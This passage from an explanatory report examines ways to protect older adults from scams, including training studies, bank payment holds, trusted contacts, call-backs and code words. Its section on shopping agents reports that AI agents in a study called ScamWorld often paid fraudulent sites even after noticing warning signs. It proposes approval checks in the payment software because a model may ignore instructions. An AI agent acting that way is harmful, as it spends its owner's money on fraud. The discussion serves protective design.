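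One group learned to notice brief facial expressions, such as flashes of fear or shame. Another learned verbal signs of deception, and a third had no training. Both trained groups got better at recognising the signs they had studied, but neither got better at detecting lies. The group trained on faces got worse at this, while the untrained group improved.

Stanley and Webster suggest that older adults may do better when they practise and follow their instincts, but they also say the training may have been too weak. The untrained group's improvement may not hold up in another study. People in general are poor at detecting lies. A meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, cited in the paper, put average accuracy at 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

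The verbal signs could also mislead people about scams. In one established checklist that Stanley and Webster describe, odd or unnecessary details count as evidence of honesty, because liars supposedly don't think to invent them. By that standard, the selfie in the Little Compton callers' story would have made it more believable. Scammers who repeat a script hundreds of times have many chances to add such details.

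Training could teach people to recognize suspicious requests instead of judging whether a caller is lying. Someone can refuse to hand cash to a courier without deciding whether the caller is honest. This approach would also apply to phone calls, where there is no face to study, and to callers who are very good actors.

### Practising as a victim or a helper

People may learn more by practising than by reading. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tested this with 144 people aged 50 or over at a community centre in China. The minimum age was low, and 54% of the participants were in their fifties. Everyone first read about tactics that scammers use in investment and health fraud, such as promising high returns at low risk or offering free services as bait.

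One group stopped there. A second chatted with GPT-4o while it played a scammer. A third advised GPT-4o as it played a potential victim who repeated the scammer's claims and asked for help. The last group only watched a scam conversation. Participants then read new scam conversations and picked out the tactics from a list of six, three of which were present. The score for each conversation was:

score = 2 × correct picks / (all picks + tactics present)

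For example, someone who picked four tactics, three of them correct, scored 6/7, or 0.86. Someone who ticked everything scored 0.67, so indiscriminate suspicion earned some credit, but less than accuracy.

People who had played the target or the helper scored higher than those who had only read. Helpers also did better than observers, but did not differ significantly from targets. No group became detectably more confident, which may be an advantage given the overconfidence that Alberts and colleagues found.

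Helping others might teach people more because they have to put the reasons into words. But helpers also practised for longer, about 5.5 minutes per conversation compared with 3.1 for targets. Helpers encountered all three tactics in 90% of their conversations, compared with 35% for targets. When targets missed a tactic, it was usually because they had lost interest or left. Leaving is what someone should do in a real scam, but in this study it reduced practice. The people who only read had no extra practice, so part of the benefit may have come from time spent on the subject.

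Every test conversation was a scam, so the results show that participants got better at naming tactics, but not that they could tell a fraudulent investment adviser from a genuine one. This is a serious gap given the results of Alberts and colleagues.

### How long the effects last

Alberts and colleagues tested participants in the same session as the lesson, when the warning signs were still fresh in their minds, but a scam call may come months later. Deng and colleagues invited people back after about a month. Among the 84 who returned with usable results, the groups no longer differed significantly.

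That doesn't necessarily mean people had forgotten what they learned. Scores in the trained groups had not fallen significantly, while the average in the reading-only group had risen a little. The first test may have taught that group something, or there may have been too few people left to detect a difference, since only 17 of those who had played the target came back.

A test with real callers would be more convincing than another quiz. Deng and colleagues cite an AARP field experiment in which people who took on the task of advising others not to fall for fraudulent telemarketing became less susceptible themselves. This fits the good results for helpers and suggests a respectful way to present training, since an older person may be happier to help protect a neighbour than to attend a class for potential victims.

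A chatbot could offer such practice cheaply and repeat it every few months, with new stories so that people don't just memorise the old ones. It should tell people when they are talking to a pretend scammer, and never ask for real account details. The exercises should also include genuine calls and messages, because someone who practises only on scams can answer every question correctly by distrusting everyone.

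## Delays, call-backs and trusted contacts

Someone who is certain the caller is a relative or a bank employee will probably dismiss a warning. A bank can still hold the payment, and a friend or relative can still ask what the money is for. Field studies suggest both steps prevent some losses. In those studies, bank staff and financial advisers intervened, so having an AI assistant intervene is still mostly a proposal.

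### Bank staff who step in

Jane Isay was 81 when a pop-up and a voice on her computer told her to ring a number about her bank account, according to Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026). The man who answered said thieves were about to take $35,000 and she should withdraw it first. He warned her not to call the bank, which he said the thieves had taken over, and told her to leave her phone on so he could direct her. The first branch she visited didn't have enough cash. At the second, the head teller already knew about her, asked whether the phone was still on, and wrote a note: "You're being scammed, don't say anything. We've called the police."

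The shortage of cash gave the bank time, and the man on the phone couldn't hear the note. Isay believed the teller even though the man had tried to turn her against the bank. An assistant could similarly show a silent message when someone opens a banking app during a call from an unknown number.

Training may help staff intervene more often. AARP (2019) reports that in the six months after training, bank and credit union employees who took its BankSafe course saved customers an average of $865 per employee, compared with $70 in a control group. The pilot involved 1,816 employees at 82 institutions.

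One case explains much of that gap. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports total savings of nearly $1 million for trained employees and $54,384 for the others, and mentions a customer who avoided losing $500,000. That customer must have dealt with a trained employee, since the others saved far less in total. Without that case, trained employees would have saved roughly five or six times as much per person as the others, instead of 12 times. They also reported over four times as many suspected cases, so part of the remaining gap may reflect better record-keeping.

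### Holding a payment

Since October 30, 2024, UK banks have had more time to hold suspicious transfers. The change added 72 hours to the maximum delay, according to the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out the conditions for a longer hold. By the end of the business day after the customer orders the payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. It must also need the extra time to question the customer or a relevant third party, and it can't hold the money for longer than necessary.

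Stopping the money before it leaves is important because banks recover little of it afterwards. They recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK payments regulator commissioned. APP stands for "authorised push payment", a transfer the customer makes because of a deception.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have also had to refund eligible victims of these scams up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that received the money pays half. This gives firms a financial reason to hold suspicious payments. Frontier Economics found that six of 12 firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary refund scheme reported new or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 that had joined. One of the 12 built a system that holds flagged payments while staff investigate. Its losses were about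 50% below its own forecast, but it also introduced new warnings and detection models, and a comparison with a forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

Across the market, the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the year after the refund rules took effect than in 2023. The largest falls were at firms where fraud rates had been highest, which suggests that the rules contributed. But the rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics could not isolate their effect. The 21% fall also can't be used to judge the delays, because firms were adding warnings, staff and better monitoring at the same time.

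The figure covers customers of all ages and counts only scams that victims reported within six months. It therefore leaves out many investment and romance scams, which victims can take much longer to recognise. Some fraud probably moved to payments outside the refund rules, such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Refunds also help people whom delays and warnings did not protect. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The regulator's own figure is higher, mainly because it excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected fraud levels, although refunds could in theory make people careless. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy.

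### When the customer defends the scammer

A hold achieves little if the customer uses it to convince the bank that the payment is genuine. *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examined 60 confirmed romance frauds at six firms. In 42% of the cases, victims gave misleading explanations, often under the scammer's influence. One victim supplied fabricated documents. The review was not specific to older adults, and it can't show how often questioning works because everyone in it had lost money.

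Two cases show how questioning fails. One customer made 15 international payments totalling £190,000 at a branch and said they were for a property. Staff did not ask for paperwork or query why the money was going to accounts in several names. Another customer wanted to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because a "partner" in the military supposedly couldn't accept anything else. Staff spoke to that customer four times without recognising the fraud.

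More persistent staff did better. One employee gave a customer case studies of romance scams and asked how they compared with the customer's experience. By the time the employee called back, the customer had become suspicious, and the bank prevented further losses. Another firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. An extra 72 hours may be plenty for a family-emergency scam, which a call to the real relative can expose, but it is short compared with a relationship that has lasted months.

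A chatbot could make 11 calls far more cheaply than a bank employee could, just as it can let a scammer spend longer on a victim for less money. But the FCA review found that one firm relied heavily on standard scripts in its app's chat, and nearly all the cases reviewed at that firm had poor outcomes. A modern chatbot can ask follow-up questions that a fixed script can't, but its developer would need to test whether it does so when a customer gives a plausible false answer.

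An assistant could ask "Who else knows about this payment?" instead of "Is anyone telling you to make this payment?", which scammers can easily prepare people for. If nobody does, it could suggest telling one person before the money goes. The question addresses the scammer's demand for secrecy, and the suggestion is useful even if the customer still believes the story. Scammers could coach people for this question too, so the assistant should also check facts that don't depend on the customer's answer, such as whether the recipient's name matches the supposed property seller's.

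### Trusted contacts and the advisers who ring them

A trusted contact is someone a customer names in advance for a financial firm to reach if it suspects fraud. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, requires them to make reasonable efforts to get a contact's name when an individual opens an account. The contact can't approve payments or make decisions about the account. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* explains that a firm can also hold a transaction if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or over, or a younger adult who can't protect their own interests because of an impairment. The hold can initially last up to 25 business days, and the firm can extend it to 55 if it has reported the case to a state authority or court.

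The best field evidence comes from similar state laws. By 2020, 30 US states had adopted laws that allowed, but did not require, investment advisers and brokers to call a trusted contact and delay suspicious withdrawals. States adopted these laws at different times, so *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) could compare how reports of financial exploitation changed in states that had a law and states that didn't yet have one.

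Financial firms' reports of suspected exploitation fell by about 14% relative to the average. The fall grew from about 9% in the first year to 23% in the second, perhaps because firms needed time to train staff and collect contacts' names. Fewer reports don't necessarily mean less exploitation, because a call to a customer's daughter might clear up a suspicion that the firm would otherwise have reported.

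Carlin and colleagues therefore also examined financial crimes recorded by the police. Crimes against people aged 65 and over fell by 3.9% in the first year and 7.2% in the second, relative to crimes against people aged 50 to 64 in the same state. States averaged 51 such crimes a month, so this is about two fewer per state each month in the first year and nearly four fewer in the second. If some criminals switched to slightly younger victims, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

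These figures include theft by relatives and carers, so they don't show that scams by strangers fell by 7%. They also don't separate the effect of phone calls from that of holds. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that nine out of ten cases there involved reaching out to a trusted contact, with a hold as a last resort. That is one official's account, but it suggests a conversation is often enough.

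Reports fell more where older people were more socially isolated. This is encouraging because DeLiema and colleagues found a link between having nobody to consult and losing money. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the later published version of the study, adds that customer complaints against advisers did not increase. Advisers who meet their clients regularly may be better placed to notice trouble than a bank that sees only the payment.

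### Relatives who help and relatives who steal

FINRA reports that in a 2024 survey of US investors of all ages, 42% said they had named a trusted contact and 53% said they hadn't. Of those without one, 81% didn't remember being asked, and 49% said they would be willing to name someone. If everyone who was willing did so, the share with a trusted contact would rise to about 68%. Asking again could therefore help a lot, and a bank's chatbot could do that during an ordinary conversation.

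Notifying a trusted contact could make things worse if that person is exploiting the older adult. Carlin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,051 suspected cases of elder financial exploitation, of which 51% involved strangers, 36% family members and 25% carers, with some cases involving more than one type of suspect. The average loss was $50,200 when the victim knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. The brokerage rules don't require a firm to notify a contact it suspects, but the firm may not know whom to suspect.

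An assistant that alerts relatives should give them as little information and power as possible. It could send "Your mother may be dealing with a scam. Please ring her", which doesn't reveal her balance or her online relationship. Relatives should not be able to approve or block payments, because an abusive son could use that power to control his mother's money. She could name two people who don't live together and choose which of them to call.

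The user also has to be able to change her trusted contacts. If a change takes effect immediately, a romance scammer could persuade her to replace her sister with him. But if it takes a week, an abusive relative stays on the list until then. One compromise would be to remove a contact immediately but wait before adding a new one.

Banks can also be too reluctant to involve families. In the FCA review, a victim's father told a branch about the fraud and the victim's vulnerabilities, but the branch did nothing. The fraud went on for nearly 18 months and cost £121,000. Some firms turned away relatives because the relatives were not authorised to discuss the account. But a bank can listen to a relative and check for fraud without telling them anything about the account.

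### Calling back and using a code word

A call-back exposes an impostor only if the person hangs up and uses a number that didn't come from the caller. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) recommends using a phone number or app that the person already trusts. Isay placed the call herself, but she used the number on the pop-up, which connected her to the scammer.

An assistant could make calling back much easier. When a caller claims to be a granddaughter, the assistant could offer a button that ends the call and rings the number saved under the granddaughter's name. If she doesn't answer, it could try her parents. If each of the three answers half the time, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for the granddaughter alone. A parent might not know where she is, though, in which case the caller's claim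 would remain unverified.

A code word works during the call, so it doesn't depend on anyone else answering the phone. The family agrees on a word in private, and the older person asks for it whenever a caller claims to be a relative and wants money. If the caller can't give it, the older person hangs up and rings the relative rather than assuming the call was a scam, since a real relative might forget the word in a crisis.

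The person also has to remember to ask for the family's word. An assistant could remind them, but it shouldn't display the word, because a frightened person might read it out. It also shouldn't accept "I'm too upset to remember" as a reason to skip the check.

Call-backs and code words are sensible advice, but none of the bank or broker studies measured how many losses they prevent. Researchers could give some families a code word, stage a harmless call months later with their consent, and record who asks for the word. The call-back is probably the better default because it needs no preparation and also works for banks and government offices.

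### Agents that must ask before they pay

A shopping agent needs a similar check, because the agents in ScamWorld often paid fraudulent websites even after noticing a warning sign. The check is safest in the payment software, outside the AI model. The agent can fill in an order, but the software won't release the money until the owner approves the payment on a separate screen. Telling the model to ask first is a weaker safeguard, because the model may not follow the instruction.

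If the agent asks about every purchase, its owner will probably start approving them without thinking. Suppose it makes 30 purchases a month, 27 of them from shops the owner has used before. Asking only about new recipients would cut the requests from 30 to three. The agent should also ask when a familiar shop requests an unusual amount or a different payment method.

An approval request that includes the agent's concerns can protect owners from the agent's mistakes. It does much less for owners a scammer has already persuaded, because they will approve the payment.

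For such cases, the agent could hold the order until the next day and offer to ring a trusted contact. It would make sense to do this only for payments that are hard to reverse, such as those to investment platforms or private individuals. The owner could still pay directly through the bank, so the agent's delay can't replace a delay by the bank. These are all proposals, and ScamWorld did not test whether human approval would have stopped the payments.

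### Singapore's power to restrict a victim's accounts

Singapore's police can restrict the bank accounts of someone who won't stop paying a scammer. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) explains that they can do this if the person is likely to transfer money, withdraw cash or draw on credit for the scammer's benefit. They consider whether the person has already sent money and is still in touch with the scammer. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, for a total of about six months. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that the government called the power a last resort and cited a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

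The police have rarely used the power. By February 15, 2026, they had issued 12 orders, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because they judged the person no longer at risk, and two had run for the maximum time. The ministry did not say whether those two people still believed the scammer.

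Ten of the 12 people applied to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved the withdrawals. They had to apply because banks said that softer restrictions, such as a transfer limit, would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritize those changes. The harsher measure therefore exists partly for technical reasons, even though a weekly limit that left enough for food and bills would be far less intrusive.

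These orders can't explain much of the recent fall in Singapore's scam losses. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that losses fell 17.9% in the first half of 2026, but it credits many other measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta. Twelve orders are also too few to show whether a restriction usually protects someone's savings or just delays the loss.

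### Autonomy and the cost of a delay

The argument for overriding someone's decision to pay is that the decision rests on a lie. A woman who sends a scammer $9,000 because she believes it will pay her granddaughter's bail has not chosen to give the money to a stranger. The argument against is that banks and police can be wrong, and that adults are entitled to spend money in ways others find foolish. A short delay is easier to defend than a refusal because the person can still make the payment afterwards.

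Ignoring what happens to the money if a genuine payment waits, a hold is worthwhile when:

chance of fraud × chance that the hold works × amount > chance that the payment is genuine × cost of the delay

Suppose an alert has a 9% chance of being right, as in the earlier example of a call detector, and a hold persuades one victim in five to stop. For a $40,000 payment, a hold prevents an average loss of $720 per alert. Because 91% of alerts delay genuine payments, the hold is worthwhile if each of those delays costs less than about $790, which is probably true of a day's wait but not of a lost house purchase. For a $50 payment, the delay would have to cost less than about a dollar.

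Longer holds place a greater burden on customers. FINRA (2026) has asked its federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to let brokers extend holds for older and impaired customers from 55 business days to 145, or about seven months. Investigations can be slow. According to FINRA, 53% of brokers surveyed in 2020 said they had been unable to resolve a case within 25 business days. But a government agency's slowness is a poor reason to keep an innocent customer from her own money. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* reports that the association, an industry group, objected to "months-long freezes" and intrusive data collection.

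### Whom to protect

Existing rules choose whom to protect in different ways, and each choice leaves a gap.

| Who gets the protection | Existing example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, when a payment looks suspicious | UK payment delays | Interrupts some genuine payments at every age |
| People who opt in | Trusted contacts at US brokers | More than half of investors surveyed hadn't named one |
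| Everyone above an age | US broker holds from age 65 | Burdens capable older people and misses younger victims |
| People with an impairment | US broker holds for impaired adults under 65 | Misses victims without a visible impairment |

Under the current brokerage rule, a firm could hold a healthy 66-year-old surgeon's money for 11 weeks on evidence that would not justify a hold on a healthy 64-year-old's. FINRA defends separate treatment partly because older people have less time to earn back what they lose, and partly because many US agencies investigate the exploitation of older adults but fewer do so for younger ones. The first is a good reason to act quickly when a retired person's savings are at stake, but it also applies to someone who retired at 58. Age was also a poor guide to who complied in the staged government scam in Chicago.

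Detecting impairment would be no better as the main test. Most of the people who complied in Chicago did not have dementia, and even a high score on the financial vulnerability scale meant only about a 13% chance of later fraud. Firms also judge vulnerability very differently. Frontier Economics found that UK payment firms identified vulnerable customers in 2% to 38% of claims. Being labelled vulnerable can help a victim get a refund, because it limits the firm's right to reject a claim for carelessness. Using the label to restrict someone's spending would be much more serious.

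Opt-in safeguards respect people's choices, but those who overestimate their ability to spot scams may never opt in. A short delay triggered by the payment, whatever the customer's age, avoids that problem. FINRA has proposed a hold for brokers of up to ten business days (five in an earlier draft) for customers of any age when the firm reasonably believes that fraud is involved.

Longer holds and alerts to relatives are more intrusive, so people should normally choose them in advance. A 70-year-old could tell her bank's assistant, "If I ever try to send more than $5,000 to someone new, wait two days and ring my sister." The assistant could repeat the instruction, ask which payments to exempt, and remind her of it once a year. It could also wait two days before cancelling the instruction, so that a scammer on the phone couldn't get her to cancel it and pay immediately.
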